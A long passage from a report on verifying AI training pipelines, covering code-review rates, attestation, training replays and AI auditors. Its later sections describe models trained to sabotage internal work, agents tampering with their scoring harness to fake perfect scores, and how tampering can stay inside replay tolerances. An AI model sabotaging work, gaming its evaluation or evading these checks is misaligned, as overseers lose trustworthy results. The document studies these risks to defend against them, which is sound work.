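| PyTorch and other compiled packages | Compile from public source, but with no routine comparison of the result |
| NVIDIA's closed libraries and driver components | Check that the file is the one NVIDIA released |
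| Processor and graphics firmware | Check the maker's signature, if the device allows it |

The closed components matter because they perform the calculations that produce the weights. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* warned about tampering at this level, and the Guix developers have no solution for the hardware that runs their builds. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats the training pipeline as a kind of compiler and considers full reproducibility difficult but possible. Even with full reproducibility, two runs that use the same tampered library could produce identical weights. To get that library's source checked, a developer has to rely on NVIDIA's employees or persuade the company to let independent reviewers read it.

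## Paid code reviews and Google's attested systems

Rebuilding a program shows that the binary matches its source, but someone still has to read the source to check whether it does anything it shouldn't. Companies pay security firms to do this, and some of the firms publish how long their reviews took.

### How fast people can read code

Programmers routinely read each other's code, mostly to catch ordinary mistakes. A checklist reposted on Cacher, a site for sharing snippets of code, recommends reading fewer than 300 lines an hour and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes, because reviewers find far fewer defects when they are tired. The checklist gives no source, but its advice to keep reviews short agrees with an article on CM Crossroads about a large case study, in which reviewers found far fewer defects per line when they read more than 200 lines at once. Someone who follows the checklist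 and does two 90-minute sessions a day can read up to about 900 lines.

Security audits are slower. *Bugdar* (2025) describes two engineers who took ten days to audit 10,000 lines of smart-contract code, which runs on a blockchain, and still missed some vulnerabilities. That is about 500 lines per engineer per day. The figure comes from a single audit, and Bugdar's developers were comparing it with their own much faster AI tool, so they had some reason to choose a slow example. Still, 500 lines a day is not far below the 900 that the checklist allows.

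The security company Trail of Bits publishes how much work went into many of its audits. Its *Google Longfellow* (2025) lists 13 issues, two of high severity, from 4.6 weeks of work on Google's software for proving facts about a digital identity document without revealing the rest of it. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from 12 weeks. If each week is 40 hours of one person's time, the audits took 184 and 480 hours, or about 14 and 17 hours per issue. The listings don't include prices, but at an assumed $400 an hour, the audits would have cost about $74,000 and $192,000.

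Most of these issues were probably honest mistakes. Deliberate tampering is harder to find because the attacker can hide it where reviewers won't look closely, as Jia Tan did by putting code in xz's test files. So both daily rates are more likely to be too fast than too slow for a search for tampering.

### A first reading of a training stack

A training stack is all the software that turns data into weights, from the web-page filters to the operating system. Leading developers keep much of theirs private, so outsiders can only guess its size. For comparison, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business-software company whose code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026.

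The table shows how long one person would take to read a stack of that size, a smaller one, and a larger one that includes most of an operating system. A person-year is 225 eight-hour days.

| Lines of source code | Person-years at 900 lines a day | Person-years at 500 lines a day | Cost at 500 lines a day and $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.9 | 8.9 | $6.4 million |
| 6.5 million | 32 | 58 | $42 million |
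| 30 million | 148 | 267 | $192 million |

The middle row is close to the 57 person-years needed to read both Olmo 3 fine-tuning sets. A large AI company could afford any of these sums, but finding the people would be harder, especially if each line needs two independent readers.

Reviewers could skip code that never runs during training, such as drivers for hardware the cluster doesn't have. To do this, they would need a reliable record of which files the build used.

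### Changes arrive faster than people can read them

The first reading of the code starts to go out of date the next day, because engineers keep changing it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the main code). The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, and the median request grew from 35 lines to 61.

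A team of 100 developers working at the earlier pace would change about 890,000 lines a year. Reading every change once would take 4.4 to 7.9 person-years, depending on which daily reading rate is right. At the later pace, the team would change 3.2 million lines, and reading them would take 16 to 29 person-years. The true totals are probably higher, because multiplying an average number of requests by a median size leaves out many of the lines in very large requests.

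He and colleagues regard this company's gains as an upper limit for most businesses, since it gave developers unlimited use of AI tools. The limit may not apply to AI companies. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

The company's reviewers did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI tools had reviewed about 84% of requests by the end. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring about ordinary bugs but not about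 backdoors, because developers don't reverse a change over a backdoor they haven't noticed.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Better code could explain part of the drop. The share of changes without signs of AI use that received any human review stayed near 80%, so people were still approving code but writing less about it. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from accounts that submit hundreds of changes with automated tools. An attacker who took over such an account would have a good chance of avoiding human review.

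Some programmers think people should review less code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) estimates that review takes 10–15% of developers' working hours in large organisations and argues that AI agents now leave too few defects for people to find. Ending human review would free 10 to 15 person-years a year for every 100 developers, about as much time as it might take to read their changes carefully for tampering. The argument is plausible for routine defects, but for tampering it depends on an AI reviewer that the attacker hasn't influenced.

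Bodkin and colleagues propose checking whether staff understand their work instead of checking every line of code. Independent auditors would choose a project and spend up to about ninety minutes questioning the people responsible for it, who couldn't use AI to answer. If the staff don't understand a quarter of their projects, auditing 17 chosen at random would have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure. This could reveal that nobody has read the code an AI agent produced. It would do much less against an insider who planted a backdoor, because that person understands the code well and only has to leave one detail out of the explanation.

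### Sharing the reading

Much of a training stack is the same at every company, because developers build on the same public packages. Mozilla's cargo-vet lets developers share reviews of packages written in the programming language Rust. A reviewer records a package's name, its version and the standard it met in a file stored with the project's code. Other projects can import the file. If none of a project's trusted reviewers has checked a package, the tool raises an error unless the project has explicitly exempted that package. For a new version, a reviewer can read just the changes since the last approved one.

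Sharing code reviews could save a lot of work because a few short packages have very many users. *RustMizan* (2026) lists the sizes of 25 Rust packages. One, once_cell, has 1.3 billion downloads but only 1,331 lines, which an auditor reading 500 lines a day would finish in under three days. All 25 have about 122,000 lines, which would take 1.1 person-years at that rate. Fifty companies reading them separately would spend 54 person-years, while two independent reviews shared among all fifty would take 2.2 person-years.

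A package's popularity is no substitute for such a record. *Cargo Sherlock* (2025) describes a tool that estimates how far to trust a Rust package. The tool rated most packages with published security advisories as safe or low-risk, largely because they were popular. This result is less alarming because some of those advisories only warned that a package was no longer maintained.

A shared record also concentrates trust, because if one of the two reviewers is dishonest, every company that imports their reviews depends on the other reviewer. The record must refer to exactly the file that users download. A researcher at Trail of Bits tested whether 25 popular package managers would notice a compromised repository adding malicious code to legitimate packages, and only two checked the integrity of everything they downloaded. Most training code is in Python and C++, so AI developers would need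 a similar record for those languages to save much work.

### Proving which software is running

A developer could pay for an excellent code review and then run different code. Attestation is meant to rule this out, even when the person checking can't inspect the machine. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how attestation works in an enclave, a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that the machine's owner can't read it.

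Suppose reviewers have approved version 12 of a training program, and the hash of that version begins with 7f3a.

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. The last hash covers the training program.
2. The processor signs these hashes with a private key derived from secrets that its maker put into the chip. It also signs a random number that the verifier has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
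3. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, then compares the hashes with the approved values. If somebody has altered one line of the program, its hash might begin with c09e, and the verifier refuses to send any data or weights.

One review can cover ten thousand machines, because they should all report the same hash. Every new version has a different hash, so people have to review each update. If version 12 already contains a backdoor, all ten thousand machines will still pass the hash check. The program's hash also doesn't cover the training documents, so the developer has to record those separately.

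Trask and colleagues point out that the verifier needs a reproducible build to know which source code a hash represents. The approved software also has to prevent later changes. If it allows remote login, for example, an administrator could alter the program after the processor has signed the report. Users still have to trust the chip's maker because the firmware is closed.

The WhatsApp audit shows how much can go wrong in the attestation software itself. Meta wanted to run AI features on users' encrypted messages without being able to read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes four ways in which an attacker could have obtained private data while users' phones accepted the attestation as valid:

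- The system loaded some settings after taking the measurement, so an insider could have used them to add malicious code.
- The measurement left out a description of the hardware, which an attacker could have altered to gain access to protected memory.
- Phones believed the firmware's own statement of which security updates it had, so old firmware with known flaws could have passed as new.
- The report contained nothing fresh from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one enclave could have reused its report indefinitely.

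Meta fixed all four before launch. They were among eight high-severity issues in the audit, a lot for a system meant to keep its operator out. The software that measures and verifies therefore needs to be read as carefully as the program it protects, and the 12 weeks were apparently worthwhile.

### What 100 person-days bought at Google

Google built Private AI Compute to process requests from people's phones on its own servers without exposing their data to staff. It relies on the same guarantee a secure training system would need, that the servers run only approved software, though it is not a training system itself. Google describes a chain of trust in which each server must pass attestation before handling requests. Google hired the security company NCC Group to examine the design and parts of the code. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives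 an unusually detailed account of the effort.

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Architecture of the whole system | 21 |
| Attestation and encryption between phones and servers, and among servers | 20 |
| Source code of the frontend server, the relay that hides users' internet addresses, the log of approved programs, and limits on outgoing connections | 44 |
| Public summary | 15 |
| Total | 100 |

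Ten consultants did the work between April and September 2025, apart from the public summary. The total is 800 hours, or 0.44 person-years, which would cost $320,000 at the assumed rate. They reported 11 findings, none above medium risk. The more serious ones could have let an attacker overload the service or, under particular conditions, use timing to work out who had sent a request.

The consultants spent only 64 of the 100 days examining components in detail. At 500 lines a day, that is enough for about 32,000 lines. They read the frontend server's code in full and noticed, for example, that a function in the shared attestation library reported success when it had no successful attestation to check. They didn't expect this to happen in normal use, but recommended making the function fail in that case.

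The review's scope excluded several important parts: the AMD platform that provides the enclaves, the phone apps and the code for the protocol that encrypts traffic between Google's servers. The consultants looked at more than 370 services that the system could send data to, but describe this as a "light-touch review". Some links to the services' definitions returned nothing, and others returned several candidates, so the consultants picked the most likely one. Spending a full day on each service would have taken 1.6 person-years, nearly four times the effort of the entire project.

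The consultants also depended on Google for evidence. They lacked permission to test whether a crashing program would save users' data, so Google's staff crashed three programs during a screen-sharing session to show that it would not. At the time, only Google and auditors it admitted could check whether components had been compromised. The consultants also couldn't tell whether some configuration files that affect security were missing from the log of approved programs. Trail of Bits found this kind of gap at WhatsApp.

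Anderson and colleagues conclude that users are well protected from a single malicious employee but not from Google as a whole. A central Google system checks the servers' attestations and issues the tokens that let them communicate, so the company could approve a modified server. The same arrangement in a training cluster would be useful against a lone insider, but much less useful against the executives whom Banerjee and Aarne single out, if they could get the organisation to approve their change.

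One review was not enough for this system. Trail of Bits lists another audit, of its server-side memory, in September 2026.

### Testing Gemini without seeing its code

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that let outside evaluators put private questions to a Gemini model without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes putting the questions and the weights inside an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI companies, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.

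According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the non-profit's software managed the submission and approval of each side's code. Both parties could first ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software. They then uploaded their confidential material, and the enclave ran only code that both had approved.

Approving code is awkward when part of it is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out sections of its code if software can confirm that the hidden sections call only functions on an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave. An evaluator could then be confident, without reading the hidden code, that it won't leak the questions.

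The actual test fell short of this. Gemini relied on some of Google's proprietary functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering for the project, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knowingly accepted this. The source of the enclave's operating system is public and outsiders had validated the way Google builds it, but nobody outside Google could reproduce an individual build, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. An evaluator who suspected Google itself would have had to trust the uninspected code, the operating system build and the attestation report without being able to check them independently.

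Trask and colleagues put the overhead of running inside the enclave at less than 5%, and describe legal agreements, human coordination and code review as the main bottleneck. They don't say how many hours these took. In a 2024 trial with a small public model and five sample questions, the secure computation took just over a minute, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Faster hardware would therefore save very little. Trask and colleagues hope that standard procedures will eventually make checking an attestation as easy as looking for the lock icon in a web browser, but someone would still have to approve the attested software.

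A list of approved functions is less helpful against tampering than against leaks. A training program made entirely of approved operations can't send data out, but it can still train on a poisoned batch. Reviewers would have to read the code that selects documents, loads checkpoints and calculates rewards. If that code came to 50,000 lines, an audit at 500 lines a day would take 100 person-days, the same as NCC Group's whole project. This would be far less work than reading millions of lines, and a sensible place to start. It would miss a few lines that an insider hid elsewhere in the program to adjust the weights directly, using only permitted arithmetic.

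## Rerunning parts of a training run to check the weights

Even if all the training code is sound, an insider could add an extra batch of data or load an altered checkpoint. Nobody could detect the change by looking at the finished weights, but a training replay, which repeats part of the run, can reveal it.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed replays as a way for governments to check that large training runs follow agreed rules. The idea builds on "proof of learning", a method for showing who trained a model. A replay has four steps:

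1. Before training, the developer fixes the documents and their order, the code, the settings and the random seeds, which are the numbers that determine the program's random choices. It gives hashes of all of these to an examiner.
2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and sends the examiner its hash.
3. The examiner then picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random.
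4. For each chosen segment, the examiner loads the first checkpoint, trains on the declared documents and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100, and someone adds an undeclared batch at step 437. A replay from step 400 to step 500 won't match the weights saved at step 500. The other nine segments will match, because each replay starts from a saved checkpoint, including any damage already in it. The examiner therefore has to rerun the altered segment to find the tampering.

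As with a sample of documents, the segments to rerun must be chosen at random only after the developer has committed to hashes of its checkpoints. *SciCheck* (2026) proposes choosing them with a number that doesn't exist until then, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger.

A checkpoint also needs more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (2026) lists the optimizer's running averages and step counters, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generators and the position in the data. Without these, even an honest replay would diverge from the original run. In a test on a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, the verifier drew ten steps to check. The first seven matched and the eighth failed, so the verifier stopped, having replayed 34 steps in total.

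### What the first experiments could detect

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) develops this into "proof of training data", a procedure for convincing an examiner that particular data produced particular weights. An attacker could cheat by starting from a model that already has a backdoor and training honestly from there. To prevent this, the procedure derives the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing a single document would completely change the order. This also makes it hard to arrange innocent-looking documents so that they push the weights in a chosen direction, because the attacker can't know the weights in advance.

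Replaying training takes a lot of compute, but other tests take less and can be run on every segment. One relies on models doing unusually well on text they have just seen. If a checkpoint came from the declared documents, the model should predict those documents better than similar text it never trained on. Testing 1% of the documents in each segment takes about 1.3% of the original training compute.

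The main experiments used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with 18 checkpoints. The low-compute test detected invented checkpoints and segments where the team had left out some of the declared data. It could not detect extra data, because an examiner can't test documents they don't know about.

The team then added undeclared data to a single segment, either 50% more ordinary web text or 5% more text from the code-sharing site GitHub. Both additions made the weights move unusually far during that segment, and a replay confirmed the mismatch. But 5% of a segment is about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents Souly and colleagues used in their experiment. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet spot inserted backdoors.

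### How much of the run to repeat

Suppose m of a run's N segments contain tampering, and the examiner reruns n segments at random. If a replay always exposes an altered segment, the chance of missing all of them is:

(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − m − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

As with poisoned documents, a 95% chance of catching at least one requires a share of roughly 3/m, unless m is very small.

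*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic numbers. It describes a model with 1.61 billion parameters, released in September 2026, that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could replay any step. Training took 80,957 steps, with a checkpoint every 100, which makes about 810 segments. It used 48 NVIDIA H100 processors for 27.8 days, or about 32,000 processor-hours. The table assumes that every segment takes the same processor time to rerun.

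| Altered segments | Segments to rerun | Share of training compute | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 770 | 95% | 30,400 |
| 10 | 209 | 26% | 8,300 |
| 81 | 28 | 3.5% | 1,100 |
| 250 | 9 | 1.1% | 360 |

At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, these checks would cost between about $1,100 and $91,000, so it would be cheap to catch an attacker who adds 250 undeclared documents in 250 different segments. But those documents would hold about 420,000 tokens, and a typical step of this run processed 4.7 million, so they could all fit into one step. The examiner would then have to repeat almost the whole run. A backdoor planted in a single step might be weaker than those Souly and colleagues produced by scattering documents through the training data, or it might fade during later training.

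Some segments are worth rerunning even if the random sample doesn't include them. Gensyn's run stopped and restarted six times, and a restart gives an attacker a good opportunity to load a tampered checkpoint. Rerunning the six segments that contain a restart would add less than 1% to the compute. Donaghy and colleagues made a similar check by comparing hashes for the steps that the cluster repeated after each restart.

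### Why honest replays can disagree

Computers round most results to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single-precision arithmetic. Adding 0.000001 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives zero, because rounding removes the small number. Subtracting 100 million from 100 million before adding 0.000001 gives the correct answer, 0.000001.

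A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units and may add their results in whatever order they finish, which can vary from one run to the next. Spreading the same batch over a different number of processors also changes how the sums are grouped. The type of processor matters too, because the software chooses different calculation routines, called kernels, for different chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that three NVIDIA processors, the A100, L40S and H100, computed slightly different outputs for this reason. The tests covered running a model, not training one, but training uses the same kind of arithmetic.

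The differences between reruns start out tiny. Qiang and colleagues repeated one part of a training step ten times with identical inputs and compared the gradients, which determine how each weight should change. The largest deviations averaged between 0.00024 and 0.00049, but they can accumulate over many steps.

An examiner therefore has to allow some tolerance. *OVIG* (2026), another replay scheme, also allows for differences between devices. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the replayed and saved weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

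An attacker can tamper with the weights by amounts small enough to fall within the examiner's tolerance. Suppose the weights move a distance of 100 in each segment, honest replays end within 1 of the saved weights, and the examiner accepts anything within 2. The attacker could push the weights by 1 in every segment and still pass. Rounding errors partly cancel because they point in many directions, but the attacker could push the same way every time. Over 810 segments, the pushes could add up to 810 if ordinary training didn't undo them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists detecting data and code built to fool partial reruns as an open problem.

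### Training that repeats bit for bit

If the software performs every calculation in a fixed order, the examiner doesn't have to allow for small differences between the original weights and the rerun. Even one extra document should change the weights, and the examiner can detect that by comparing hashes of the two sets.

The easier form of repeatable training gives identical results only on the same kind of machine with the same setup. Qiang and colleagues found that it can slow one part of training, the backward pass through the model's attention layers, by up to 37.9%. Their scheduling method made that part up to 1.28 times faster than the standard repeatable version. Other parts of training usually lose little speed. Qiang and colleagues describe repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry, mainly because it helps engineers find the causes of failures.

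The largest model described as using such software appears to be the bigger version of *DeepSeek-V4*, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reports "minimal performance overhead" from the software, which it presents as an aid to debugging and consistent training. Outsiders would also need the training data and checkpoints to replay any part of the run.

Gensyn aimed for identical results on different kinds of hardware, including ordinary processors and Apple's graphics chips. This made training about 5.2 times slower than with well-optimized standard software on the six servers used for the run. Gensyn also hashed the model's state at every step, which raised the slowdown to about 6.7 times, though Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of that added time. Even a fivefold slowdown would have stretched Olmo 3's pretraining and the two stages after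 it from 47 days to nearly eight months.

Rerunning training on another company's chips should expose tampering in NVIDIA's closed libraries, much as a second compiler exposes a backdoor in the first. However, Gensyn's calculation library is proprietary and runs on all of the supported hardware, so it has to be trusted too. For now, repeatable training on one kind of hardware is more realistic for a large developer, since it defends against most insiders and costs much less.

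Reinforcement learning is harder to replay because the model writes much of its own training material during training, so Choi and colleagues exclude it. An exact replay has to reproduce the model's answers as well as the updates to its weights, and developers often use separate software for the two tasks. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes how to make both programs add numbers in the same order, so that they compute identical probabilities. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, repeatable text generation at first reduced processing speed by about 61.5%. Developers later cut this slowdown to about 34% and helped extend repeatable generation to reinforcement learning.

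An examiner could also repeat only the recorded actions in the training environment and check that they earn the recorded rewards. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) points out that this shows nobody altered the record afterwards, but doesn't show that the claimed training procedure produced it.

### Storing the checkpoints

In Gensyn's model, each weight takes two bytes and the optimizer's two running averages for it take another eight, so a checkpoint is about 16 gigabytes. All 810 checkpoints take about 13 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need about 16 terabytes per checkpoint at the same ten bytes per parameter, and 810 of them would take about 13 petabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $260,000 a month, which a company that can train such a model could afford.

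Developers could store fewer checkpoints. Under *SciCheck*, the examiner draws segments after each full pass through the data, and the developer then deletes the checkpoints the examiner didn't choose. That wouldn't help with a run like Gensyn's, which ended before completing one pass, but the examiner could draw segments every week instead. But anyone who later wants to audit the model's development couldn't use the deleted checkpoints. Choi and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints less often. The developer would then retrain a chosen segment while saving them more often, and the examiner would pick a shorter stretch of that segment to rerun.

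Anyone with the checkpoints has something close to the finished model, so every extra copy increases the risk of theft. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes giving encrypted checkpoints to a public data trust, but acknowledges that developers may be reluctant to reveal their weights. Shavit would leave the data and checkpoints with the developer and give the examiner only hashes. The replay would run on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections.

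Shavit's arrangement seems more practical, as long as the staff who run the training can't delete or replace the checkpoints. The trusted cluster could be expensive because it needs hardware similar to the developer's. People would also have to inspect and guard it.

### Cryptographic proofs instead of replays

A cryptographic proof of training would let the examiner check a mathematical certificate instead of repeating the work. The developer's computers would produce the certificate alongside the weights, and it would be practically impossible to make a valid one for a calculation that never took place. The proof could cover every step, so an attacker couldn't hide tampering in a segment that nobody reruns. It could also keep the data and weights secret from the examiner.

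The obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proof. In 2023, Choi and colleagues called such methods "impractically slow", and Shavit judged that they couldn't scale to the largest models. The 2026 schemes in *SciCheck*, *ReplayAudit* and *OVIG* still rely on reruns. Rerunning an entire training run takes about as much compute as the original, so a proof that needs more than that would be worthwhile mainly for its secrecy, or when the examiner has no suitable hardware.

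### What a match leaves open

If every segment of a run matches exactly, the declared data and code produced the final weights, but those weights may still contain a backdoor. The contractor's forty poisoned question-and-answer pairs would pass this check, and so would an approved line of code that quietly changes a reward. Donaghy and colleagues note that replay doesn't remove biases from a model, though auditors can use it to identify exactly which data could have caused them.

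A replay therefore replaces human work with computation only for checking whether the model trained on the stated data. Reading the Olmo 3 pretraining mix would still take 173,000 person-years, but without a replay the readers couldn't be sure that the model had trained on the text they read.

The replay itself needs fairly little human work. Suppose the replay software has 20,000 lines and reviewers read 500 lines a day, which takes 40 person-days. If ten segments then fail to match for innocent reasons, and an engineer needs two days to find each reason, that adds 20 more. The total is 60 person-days, or about 0.27 person-years. Each later change to the software would need another review.

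A match also can't reveal models that the developer didn't declare. A dishonest developer could let examiners replay a clean run and then deploy different weights, so someone has to check that the deployed weights have the same hash as the clean run's final weights, for example through attestation. Finding secret training runs takes far more people. Under Shavit's plan, inspectors would visit data centres and examine chips for traces of undeclared training. They would need to examine about 232,000 out of 10 million chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take 232 inspectors. A company worried only about its own insiders could skip most of that work if it has a reliable record of what its chips are doing.

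## AI auditors of research code and models

A training replay does not check the approved code and data themselves, so someone still has to judge whether they have been tampered with. AI auditors could do much of that review. To test how well auditors do this, researchers have deliberately altered code and models and measured how often the auditors notice.

### Nine research codebases

In April 2026, Gan, Bhatt and colleagues published ASMR-Bench (Auditing Sabotage Bench), which uses the code of nine machine-learning studies. Each study has an honest version of the code, which reproduces a main finding, and one or two sabotaged versions, which reach a different finding. An auditor received the paper and one version of the code, which had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. The auditor then estimated the probability of sabotage and listed five possible repairs, starting with the most likely.

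The benchmark scores these probabilities by AUROC, the chance that an auditor rates a random sabotaged version as more suspicious than a random honest one. Ten sabotaged and ten honest versions make 100 such pairs, so an auditor that ranks 77 of them correctly scores 0.77, while guessing scores about 0.5.

The best auditor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.77. Its first repair was right for 42% of the sabotaged versions, and at least one of its five repairs was right for 53%. People with AI help scored 0.68. Their first repair was right for 38%, and at least one of their five was right for 54%.

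Each person had 15 minutes to read the paper and an hour and 45 minutes to audit the code, or two hours per codebase. At the $400 an hour assumed for paid code reviews, an audit would cost $800, and one person could do 900 a year. But two hours is very short compared with the roughly 184 hours Trail of Bits spent on Google's identity software. The human auditors said they had too little time and relied heavily on AI to understand the code, so a longer human audit might well do better.

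Auditors often found it easy to spot something odd, but they struggled to tell sabotage from the many honest mistakes and questionable choices in real research code.

Changing how AI auditors work together has helped only a little so far. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods on the same benchmark. Having AI models debate in front of an AI judge gave little or no benefit over a lone judge. Using many agents, each investigating one narrow possibility, raised AUROC by about 0.09, which was within the noise.

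### Later models on a harder test

The clearest scores for newer models come from a different test, published in November in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). An expert carried out ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged repeats, free to interfere at any stage from design to final report. The repeats contained 33 separate acts of sabotage, 17 of which were essential to the false conclusions.

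Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits of up to 90 minutes each, which comes to at most 156 hours in total, or about seven hours per project. Unlike the AI auditors, they could run experiments, with no limit on computing power. They could also use AI assistants.

| Auditor | AUROC | Acts of sabotage fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 0.59 | 17% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 32% |
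| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 26% |

The human score was not significantly better than chance. The newest models probably did better, but with only ten experiments and one saboteur, the difference could be luck. Their AUROC is no higher than Gemini's on ASMR-Bench, but the two tests are too different for this to show that AI auditors have stopped improving. The saboteur also knew the honest result in advance, which a real attacker might not.

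Additional audits identified more of the sabotage. Two audits by either of the newest models identified 17 of the 33 acts at least partly, as many as all the human audits combined. Even combined, the human and AI reports did not fully identify 13 of the acts, including five of the essential ones. No auditor diagnosed the two attacks that the saboteur had expected to be the hardest to catch.

AI auditors do much better when there is one definite mistake to find. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) planted single errors in papers that evaluate public policy. The first reasoning models found about 30% of such errors, and by July 2026 the best model found 99%. Long records of an agent's work are harder to audit. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test on 169 such records, in which typically one command out of hundreds was a cheat.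 The best model scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Searching for tampering in a training pipeline is probably more like auditing the records than the papers.

### Anthropic's audit of three saboteurs

An auditor can also question a model instead of reading code. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. Two other versions had no sabotage training.

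An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts by putting the five models into simulated situations. Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

On its own, the automated auditor identified only one saboteur. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it averaged the scores and condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. All five models also misbehaved in other ways, which hid the difference between them. Bowman found the missing evidence by reading some of the highest-scoring transcripts.

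Reading all 2,100 transcripts at ten minutes each would have taken 350 hours, so the software's scores saved nearly all of the human work. Most of the failure came from summarizing the results as an average, and a developer could improve on this by passing the worst transcripts to a person instead. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated auditor would have succeeded without human help if the models had otherwise behaved as well as Anthropic's public ones.

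The exercise was also easy in other ways. Some of the saboteurs stated their goal outright in their private reasoning, and they sometimes sabotaged coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic. An auditor would have much less to find if a secret loyalty appeared only after a trigger.

### Tampering with the software that scores an agent

Some AI agents improve themselves by rewriting their own harness, the software that runs the agent, scores its results and selects which version to keep. An agent could appear to improve by tampering with this software, for instance by replacing its measured accuracy with a perfect score. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, September 2026) measured how well AI auditors catch such edits.

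In one experiment, an AI model planted pairs of edits in real changes to harness code. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose, but only one was tampering. The auditor received the whole change and the original files, and had to name the tampered lines. One run covered 1,801 samples.

| Auditor | Tampered edits located | Honest edits wrongly flagged | Cost per run |
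|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.7% | 7.4% | $68.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 48.2% | 35.2% | $3.60 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |

Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, cost less than half a cent per sample. At the later pace, the team of 100 developers in the section on code reviews would make about 53,000 changes a year. If those changes were about as long as the samples, reading them all would cost about $230 with Luna and about $7,200 with Sol.

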